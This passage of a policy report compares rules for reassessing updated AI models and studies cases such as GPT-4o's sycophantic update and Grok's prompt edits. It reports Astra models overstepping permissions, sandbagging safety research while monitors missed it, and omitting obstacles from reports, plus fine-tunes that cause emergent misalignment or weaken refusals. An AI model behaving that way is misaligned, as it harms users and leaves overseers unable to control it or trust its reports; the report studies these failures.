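If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. The FDA is stricter during a validity assessment, when changes to the drug need prior approval. But a model version that skipped part of the full assessment does not appear eligible to be the next reference model. This should limit drift across many updates, since the company can't just compare each version with the one before it.

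### When a customer's fine-tune creates a new provider

The AI Act puts its duties on a model's "provider", normally the company that developed it. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a customer who fine-tunes the model also takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the customer can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

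Few fine-tunes come close to the fallback threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of one). If a law firm trained a model with 100 billion weights on 100 million tokens of contracts, it would use about 6 × 10^19 operations. It would need about 55,000 times as many to reach the threshold.

The rule is easy to apply because the customer can calculate the computing power it used from its own records. It also protects small firms from duties meant for the largest developers. But computing power measures how much training the customer did and doesn't measure what the model learned. A customer could remove a model's safeguards with a small fine-tune and stay far below the threshold. Most of the duties would then stay with the original developer, which may not know that the fine-tune exists.

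### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Under the Act, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The Act doesn't define "substantially modified", but it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning.

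California requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Like California, the FDA left its key terms undefined, but its examples and guidance apply to every company. Because California lets each developer write its own test, two developers could make the same change and only one might have to publish a report.

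The contents of the report also depend on the developer's size. All frontier developers must give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. A company can publish all this in a system card, so each update does not necessarily need a separate document. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

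New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Because the amended Act follows California's approach, it probably also leaves developers to decide what counts as a substantial modification.

### Google DeepMind: has the model become more capable?

Company policies came before these laws and influenced them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such policies as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Not all of the policies cover repeated testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies address how often to evaluate models. It does not include Cohere, xAI or NVIDIA among the nine, although their policies had rules on accountability.

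Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the clearest test for an updated model. The company fully assesses a new frontier model for dangerous abilities before first releasing it to outsiders, except in low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment only if it meets two conditions. It must have meaningful new abilities or materially better performance, and the company must believe that the improvement could undermine its case for accepting the model's risks. Google DeepMind calls such a change a "substantial modification". California uses almost the same phrase but does not define it.

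To apply the test, Google DeepMind checks versions of a model after a round of later training. It considers each version's origin, size, general benchmark scores and the types of data it handles. It may also run short versions of its tests for dangerous abilities. A round of training that made a model much better at writing code would meet the first condition. The company might still decide against a full assessment if the short tests showed that the model was far from able to assist a serious cyberattack.

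The company compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than the last one it released. It also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the levels it considers critical, because a model might otherwise cross a critical level before the next full assessment.

### OpenAI: capability and conditions of use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to a new or updated model that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of ability not covered by an existing report on its safeguards. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally. It also covers a significant change in how people can use an existing model, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI's examples include letting customers fine-tune the model and publishing its weights.

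Smaller updates qualify only if they bring "unexpectedly significant" gains in ability. If a model was below OpenAI's "High" danger level and OpenAI fine-tunes it, or compresses it by storing the weights less precisely, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, decides unclear cases. But OpenAI can discover an unexpected gain only by looking for it, so it has to do some testing before it can decide that an update is minor.

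The framework relies on automated tests for this reason. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep up, with occasional slower expert studies to check those tests. A covered model goes through the automated tests before release. The Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results and can ask for a deeper study, such as a biology laboratory experiment.

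In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) said the older framework remained the foundation of its approach, but the two define harm differently. The older one concerns thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer one includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so an update could matter under the newer policy but not under the older one.

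OpenAI follows the EU code's rules on updating Model Reports, but with slightly looser wording. Under the code, a company must give the AI Office an updated report every six months unless an exception applies. OpenAI commits to deciding every six months whether an update is necessary, and considers it unnecessary if the model's abilities have not "materially" changed. The code's exception does not include the word "materially". OpenAI also writes that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, which the code requires throughout the model's life. These differences give OpenAI more room to treat a change as minor, though they may not matter in practice because companies that sign the code remain bound by its text.

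The update rules in that document cover only models subject to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI also uses the document as its framework under California law, but the document has no test for when a model is "substantially modified".

OpenAI has been changing its requirements along with its models. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework because its Astra model had come close to the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework, in which OpenAI had expected to update the rules before any model became that capable.

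By November the company had added another kind of trigger, based on who can use a model and what it can access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated computer systems, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI reassesses whether the combined safeguards suit the model's abilities and access. The same weights can therefore need a new review just because more people will use them. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's standards.

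### Anthropic: addenda and periodic Risk Reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to have numerical triggers for reassessing a model. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could release a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the danger thresholds, or if the required stronger safeguards were in place. A new full assessment was due when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in training methods.

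Claude Opus 4.1 fell below both limits. Anthropic released it in August 2025, less than three months after Claude Opus 4, and published an addendum to the earlier model's system card instead of a new card. Its policy did not require a full assessment, but the company still ran some safety tests. An addendum is sensible for a modest update, because readers can see what the company tested again and what it carried over. But it also makes the original card more important, because any mistake there now affects two models.

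Anthropic replaced this system in February 2026. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models available to the public on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. It still publishes system cards with new models, but a new model does not automatically lead to a new Risk Report.

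If Anthropic releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose main risks it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis of that model without waiting for the next report. If it concludes that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The analysis can appear in a system card or another public document. The policy gives no number for "significantly", so Anthropic has more discretion than it had under the fourfold rule.

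Periodic reports suit a company that updates its models often, because one document can cover several small releases and show how they affect the overall risk. But they can omit short-lived versions. If Anthropic released a version in March and replaced it in April, a report covering the models available in May would not have to include it. Anthropic must also either keep to the safeguards described in its last report or record significant departures from them, usually in the next report. As with a drug company's annual report, readers may learn of a change months after it took effect.

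Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. The policy requires an outside review when a report covers models above its threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits information needed to judge the risk.

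### What each trigger measures and who decides

| Rule | What it measures | What triggers action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines | Compute | A modification uses more than a third of the original training compute | The company that modifies the model |
| EU code, change to a model | Capability, behaviour and access | The change materially undermines the case for accepting the risk | The developer |
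| EU code, routine update | Time | Six months have passed and no exception applies | The calendar, though the developer judges the exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Not specified | The model is "substantially modified" | The developer, by a method it publishes |
| Google DeepMind | Capability | A material gain could undermine the case for accepting the risk | Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Capability and conditions of use | The model could reach a danger level that existing safeguards do not address | The Safety Advisory Group, in unclear cases |
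| OpenAI, stage reviews | Access | The model moves to employees or to the public | OpenAI, through a safety review |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy | Compute and time | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Risk Reports | Time | Three to six months have passed | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, extra analyses | Capability and risk | A model significantly exceeds those already analysed | Anthropic |

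None of these rules gives an outside body time to check the developer's classification before release, whereas a CBE-30 supplement gives the FDA that time. An AI developer that wrongly considers an update minor may have no reason to report it, so a regulator might learn of the mistake only after an incident.

The company policies also focus mainly on gains in dangerous abilities, which are easier to score than changes in behaviour. An update that made a chatbot flatter its users or give worse advice to people in distress would probably not meet Google DeepMind's test or count as a significant capability gain at OpenAI. The EU code is broader because it covers a model's tendencies and includes public mental health among the things companies should consider when they look for systemic risks. But the developer would first have to identify the problem as a systemic risk, and then choose a test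 that could detect it.

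## A routine model update: GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that caused it to flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. AI researchers call this fault sycophancy, which means seeking the user's approval at the expense of honest or useful answers. The model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then explained in some detail how it had trained, tested and approved it.

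### From release to rollback

OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. In that day's entry in its *Model Release Notes*, the company mentioned improvements to memory and to problem-solving in science and mathematics, along with "subtle changes" to how the model responded. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. He also admitted that it "glazes too much", slang for flattery, and promised a fix, the news site The Decoder reported.

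OpenAI spent the next two days watching early usage and feedback, and users were already complaining. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more worrying reports, including one in which ChatGPT praised a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls.

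Late on Sunday night, OpenAI edited the system prompt, replacing an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid flattery. The blogger Willison (2025) published both versions. An OpenAI employee's first post seemed to blame the old prompt, but OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" line was not the cause and that the edit was a stopgap.

The full rollback began on Monday 28 April. It took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Free users had the earlier version by Tuesday, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

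The earlier version, from late March, was also too flattering. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates, which included the March one, had made the chatbot sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not return to an even older version because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Being able to reverse an update in a day is less useful if the previous version has a milder form of the same fault.

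### What changed in training

To prepare an update, OpenAI tests many small adjustments to the training process separately, combines them into one model and evaluates the result. The April adjustments included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model flatter users.

One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

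Changes that are harmless individually can add up, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary signal favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 2 points, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.8 points towards flattery. Any one change leaves the frank answer 1.2 points ahead, so training still favours it, but all three together put the flattering answer 0.4 points ahead, and training starts to favour that instead. Testing each change separately would not reveal the reversal.

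OpenAI has not published the real weights, so nobody outside the company can check how closely this matches what happened. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which teams at OpenAI concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. Memory's role is less certain. OpenAI had seen it make flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

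ICH Q12 covers this kind of cumulative risk for drugs. OpenAI did test the combined model before releasing it, but none of the tests measured flattery.

### What the release checks found

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, using prepared sets of questions | Generally good, including on behaviour |
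| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of many candidate versions |
| Expert testing | Whether the model felt helpful and followed OpenAI's principles in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Small user trial | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily |

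The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, but flattery can hurt a user who has no bad intentions. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release.

The user trial was an A/B test, in which the company gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. It was poor evidence on flattery because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on those ratings will make the model more flattering, and it will then do well in the trial.

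The remaining check was hands-on testing by experts. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not explicitly made it part of this testing, and it said that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. However, the New York Times reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI staff had identified the problem as sycophancy before the release.

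OpenAI could also have tested specifically for sycophancy before release, but it did not. Its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet made their work part of the release process. Sycophancy was a known risk, unlike the nitrosamines in valsartan, which had surprised the regulators who reviewed the drug.

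### Why OpenAI overruled its testers

The update had good test scores, but some experienced people had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI released it because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison considered the decision the biggest mistake of the episode.

The testers were at a disadvantage because they had only an impression to weigh against the numbers. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure inside the company. The company had no comparable score for whether a model felt right, and apparently no rule for how much unease was enough to stop a release.

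OpenAI had some reason to overrule the testers, since staff who try many versions will probably dislike some that turn out to be fine. OpenAI has not said how often their doubts proved correct, and in its account it did not explain why the update couldn't have waited while someone investigated. In July 2025 Georgetown Law was still asking who had authorised the release and what threshold the update had to meet.

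### Which category would it have been?

OpenAI had no reporting categories like the FDA's, but it plainly thought the change was minor. It expected a "fairly subtle update", did not proactively announce it, and later admitted that the release notes said too little. A drug company that saw a change this way would have put it in its annual report. Because OpenAI published a note on the day it completed the rollout, one could generously class the update as a CBE-0.

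The note would have been too vague even for an annual report. It described the model as "more proactive" but gave no test results and did not mention the new reward signal.

The update's category should depend on what OpenAI knew before release, so the bad outcome does not by itself put it in the strictest one. OpenAI had changed what the training rewarded, knew that sycophancy was a risk in this model, and was about to give the new version to hundreds of millions of people. These facts seem enough to put the update in a moderate category with a waiting period, even if every test had gone well.

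The expert testers' unease should then have moved the update to a higher change category, as an unexpected breakdown product does for a drug. OpenAI instead weighed that unease against good results from other tests, which the drug rule would not have allowed.

It is hard to say how much harm the update did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases were not limited to the few days in April, so they don't show what this update caused. But they suggest that a change in a chatbot's manner can have serious consequences for some users, which is a reason to consider such changes carefully before release.

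### Would a fuller record have helped?

A longer wait before release might have achieved very little. Users found the fault within two days once the update was public, but another 30 days of the same internal tests would probably have produced the same good scores. Flattery could still have counted as a success in the small trial after another month.

With a fuller description, an outside reviewer could have asked what the thumbs-up ratings might encourage, or compared the Model Spec with the list of tests and noticed that nobody was testing the rule against sycophancy. The testers' objections would have been even more useful, provided that OpenAI included them, because a record containing only scores would have made the update look ready.

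A test for flattery needs to cover conversations that continue past the model's first reply. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models on 390 conversations in which the model might flatter the user and 110 in which the user deserved some validation. About 94% of the flattery failures came after the first reply, so a test that scores only that reply would miss nearly all of them.

Efforts to reduce flattery can also go too far. With an ordinary system prompt, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of the flattery scenarios. Prompting it to put accuracy first cut this to 3.1%, but the model then withheld deserved validation in 15.5% of the other cases, up from 0.9%. A developer that set a pass mark only for flattery might approve a model that is cold to people in distress. An emergency edit like the one OpenAI made on Sunday night carries the same risk.

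### What OpenAI changed afterwards

On 2 May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trial looked good. It was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and it planned to give hands-on testing more weight and release some updates to volunteers first. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

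Outsiders can check only some of this. According to Georgetown Law, by July 2025 OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. But OpenAI does appear to be using the new tests. When it made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, it said that internal tests showed no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. For an October update to the same model, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compared the new version with the August one on new tests of emotional reliance and mental health, a kind of comparison that was missing in April.

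The release notes have improved less consistently. In June 2025 OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The next day it listed known limitations for an update to ChatGPT's voice. But its notes on two updates to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 describe only improvements. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 spent thinking about its answers and accidentally lowered the "Extended" setting too. The note explaining this is dated 4 February, more than three weeks later.

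The best evidence that a model's behaviour can now stop its launch came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that in tests the model had sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission.

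Faults still reach released models. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it had already released, completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research and 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. It reported essentially no gap for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's researchers noticed the problem in their own work, but its monitors missed it in most of those sessions, according to extracts in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

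Later that month OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In the system card, OpenAI disclosed that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, as thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes. OpenAI had found this regression before the launch and decided it was not serious enough to block the release.

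## Fine-tunes, prompt edits and serving changes

Some very small changes have had large effects, both in experiments and in chatbots that millions of people were using. A developer that tests large changes thoroughly and small ones lightly could therefore miss important effects. Size is at least easy to measure, whether as the computation a fine-tune uses, the number of words edited in a system prompt or the share of requests a server change affects. The EU also relies on size when it uses the amount of computation to decide whether a customer's fine-tune makes the customer a provider.

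### A fine-tune on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. They used 6,000 examples, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of the same effect. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others.

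The apparent purpose of the code mattered more than the code itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same flawed code presented as material for a security course. The two datasets were nearly identical in text and therefore in size.

The fine-tune used very little computation. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's size, but if the model has 100 billion weights and each example is 300 tokens long, one pass through 6,000 examples covers 1.8 million tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, the fine-tune takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.8 × 10^6, or about 10^18, operations. That rate fits the European Commission's worked example in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The total is one ten-millionth of a training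 run of 10^25 operations and about one three-millionth of the EU's fallback threshold for fine-tunes. If the model were ten times larger, the fine-tune would still be only a millionth of the training run.

Wang and colleagues found the same effect outside programming. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, using the same number of examples each time. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong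 ones, and a person checking the data is more likely to miss them.

The proportion of bad data also mattered. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples while keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the answers were wrong for health advice, but it took three-quarters for code.

Other researchers have since found the effect in many models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Turner and colleagues got a rate of about 40% from a model with 14 billion weights, and 99% of its answers were still coherent. They also produced the effect by training only a small component added to one of the model's weight matrices. The studies used different questions and graders, so these rates cannot be used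 to rank the models or data sets.

### Why the bad behaviour spreads

One common explanation is that the model already contains the bad behaviour, because it learned from an enormous amount of text to imitate many kinds of character, including villains and con artists. Training it on bad advice can then make such a character more likely, along with the character's other habits. This would also explain why the security course made such a difference, since a teacher can show students flawed code without being a villain.

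Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into simpler components, to look for components that became more active after the fine-tunes. One component responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" component made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

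*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a similar test, in which blocking a small set of internal directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Strengthening the same directions in a model that had never been fine-tuned raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. Editing the weights after fine-tuning did not remove the tendency to give misaligned answers.

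*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers the rival explanation that the fine-tune also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. Both could happen at once. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because the evidence for each explanation comes from different models, data and training methods, which makes the explanations hard to test against each other.

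### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. This is a more common problem for customers, most of whom have no reason to train a model on bad advice. Qi and colleagues reported it in 2023, and He and colleagues studied it further in 2024.

Later experiments found the same thing. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), two older models, LLaMA-2 7B and a Mistral model of the same size, became more likely to comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics, on classifying sentences as positive or negative, or on computer code. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on school mathematics substantially weakened the safety of two other small models, though less than openly harmful data did.

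The largest increase comes from models that process sound. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from below 10% to as much as 87.12% when the recordings lay close to harmful ones in the model's internal representation. The models could still recognise a harmful request but no longer refused it. The recordings were deliberately selected to have a bad effect, so the result shows how far harmless data can push a model rather than what a typical customer should expect.

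Researchers have several explanations for why refusals are fragile. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites work suggesting that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a small part of the weights, so a fine-tune can disturb it while changing little else. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists other possible causes, including a few unusual training examples and overly aggressive training settings.

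The number of fine-tuning examples is a poor predictor of these effects. A law firm could fine-tune a model on its contracts, get the answers it wanted, and never notice that the model had also become more likely to explain how to make a weapon, because none of its staff would ask it to.

### Many fine-tunes do very little

Domingues and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons so far. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 data sets known to cause misalignment, for a total of 104 combinations. They used 3,202 test items to check for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and helping with dangerous activities. They left out items on the same subject as the training data, since a model trained to give bad medical advice will naturally give more of it.

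The score is the increase in bad behaviour divided by the largest possible increase. If a model behaved badly in 20% of its answers before the fine-tune and 60% afterwards, the increase is 40 points out of a possible 80, so the score is 0.5. Average scores across the same 13 data sets ranged from 0.001 to 0.565 for the eight models, with no clear link to model size.

The best and worst scores call for some caution. The worst model, Ministral-3-14B, also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. The best, Qwen3.8-27B, has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left a large part of the model unchanged. The researchers also ran each combination only once.

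Twelve of the 13 data sets had a harmless counterpart with the same questions but good answers. Fine-tuning on these counterparts produced almost no misalignment. This is good evidence that fine-tuning does not usually make a model broadly malicious by itself, and it agrees with Wang and colleagues' results from training GPT-4o on correct answers.

Whether disturbing training data causes misalignment may depend on its form. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activated the same kinds of villainous character, and found stories about domination and harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as artificial questions and answers did. A developer who checks a data set by counting disturbing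 documents could therefore worry about the wrong ones.

The damage can also be easy to repair. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code on 120 examples of secure code, which cut its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well. On a wider set of tests, however, some bad behaviour remained above its original level even after more training.

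The near-zero result for harmless data is hard to reconcile with the experiments on refusals. Domingues and colleagues made only one pass through the data with fairly gentle training settings, which may explain part of the difference. Several of the refusal experiments also used older or smaller models. Neither explanation is certain, so it would be unwise to assume that a model's refusals survive fine-tuning on harmless data.

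The choice of test also matters, because a developer that repeated only a short standard test could conclude that nothing had changed. In the comparison by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions that researchers usually ask to detect emergent misalignment, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tunes with identical results on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

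### Grok's prompt in May 2025

Editing a system prompt requires no model training. xAI's chatbot Grok replies to public posts on the social network X, so a bad instruction in its system prompt can immediately affect many people.

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an xAI employee changed Grok's instructions to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about video games, baseball and the renaming of a streaming service, according to Associated Press' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025). When a computer scientist posted a photograph from a dog show and asked whether it was true, Grok replied about attacks on white farmers.

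xAI fixed the prompt the same day and explained itself late on Thursday. It called the edit an unauthorised modification that broke its policies, and said the change had got round the normal review process, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025). In February another employee had changed Grok's instructions without asking anyone, that time to suppress criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

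The May edit may have had a second effect. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested an explanation, still unconfirmed, that the altered prompt also told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream accounts and Grok applied this to a subject nobody had intended.

xAI promised three controls. It would publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change, add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

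### Grok's prompt in July 2025

The next failure came less than two months later, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI updated code that supplied instructions to Grok. The update unexpectedly restored instructions the company had stopped using, according to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Under those instructions, Grok was supposed to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, reply like a human, keep the conversation engaging, and not worry about offending people who were politically correct.

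On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It suggested that a user's Jewish surname explained an offensive post, then repeated stereotypes about Jews when people asked what it meant (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission.

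xAI said the old instructions made Grok copy extremist views from the posts around it and ignore its values in order to be engaging. NPR pointed to a different line, which xAI had added over the preceding weekend and removed on Tuesday 8 July. It told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. The two accounts are compatible, since several instructions pushing in the same direction could have combined, but outsiders can't check how much each contributed.

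The controls from May did not prevent this. At least one of the lines xAI blamed was missing from its published prompt history, as Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. Anyone checking the published prompt for dangerous instructions would not have found that line. xAI updated the history by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically. Review might also have failed because whoever approved the July change saw only a code update and not the instructions it would restore.

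xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. It had identified the harmful lines by removing instructions and watching how Grok's behaviour changed. The same experiment could have worked before release, provided that xAI had tested the prompt Grok would actually receive.

Few AI companies publish their system prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) listed no system prompt disclosure for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic published the prompts for its chat application and promised to log changes, but left out the descriptions of some tools.

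A prompt edit can also help, as OpenAI's emergency edit against flattery did in April 2025.

### When the weights and the prompt stay the same

Changes to the serving software and hardware can make a model's answers worse, even though they seem like the safest kind because the developer is trying to run the same model with the same instructions. Three faults of this kind affected Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more problems from the spring of 2026, in its programming assistant Claude Code and related products. One was a serving fault, and the other two were a lower default for computing effort and a prompt edit.

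| Start | What changed | Effect | Main fix or reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Some requests went to servers meant for very long inputs | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| 25 August 2025 | A wrong setting on one type of chip | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| 25 August 2025 | New code for choosing the next word | The likeliest word sometimes disappeared from the options | 4 and 12 September |
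| 4 March 2026 | Claude Code's default effort went from high to medium | Users found it less intelligent | 7 April |
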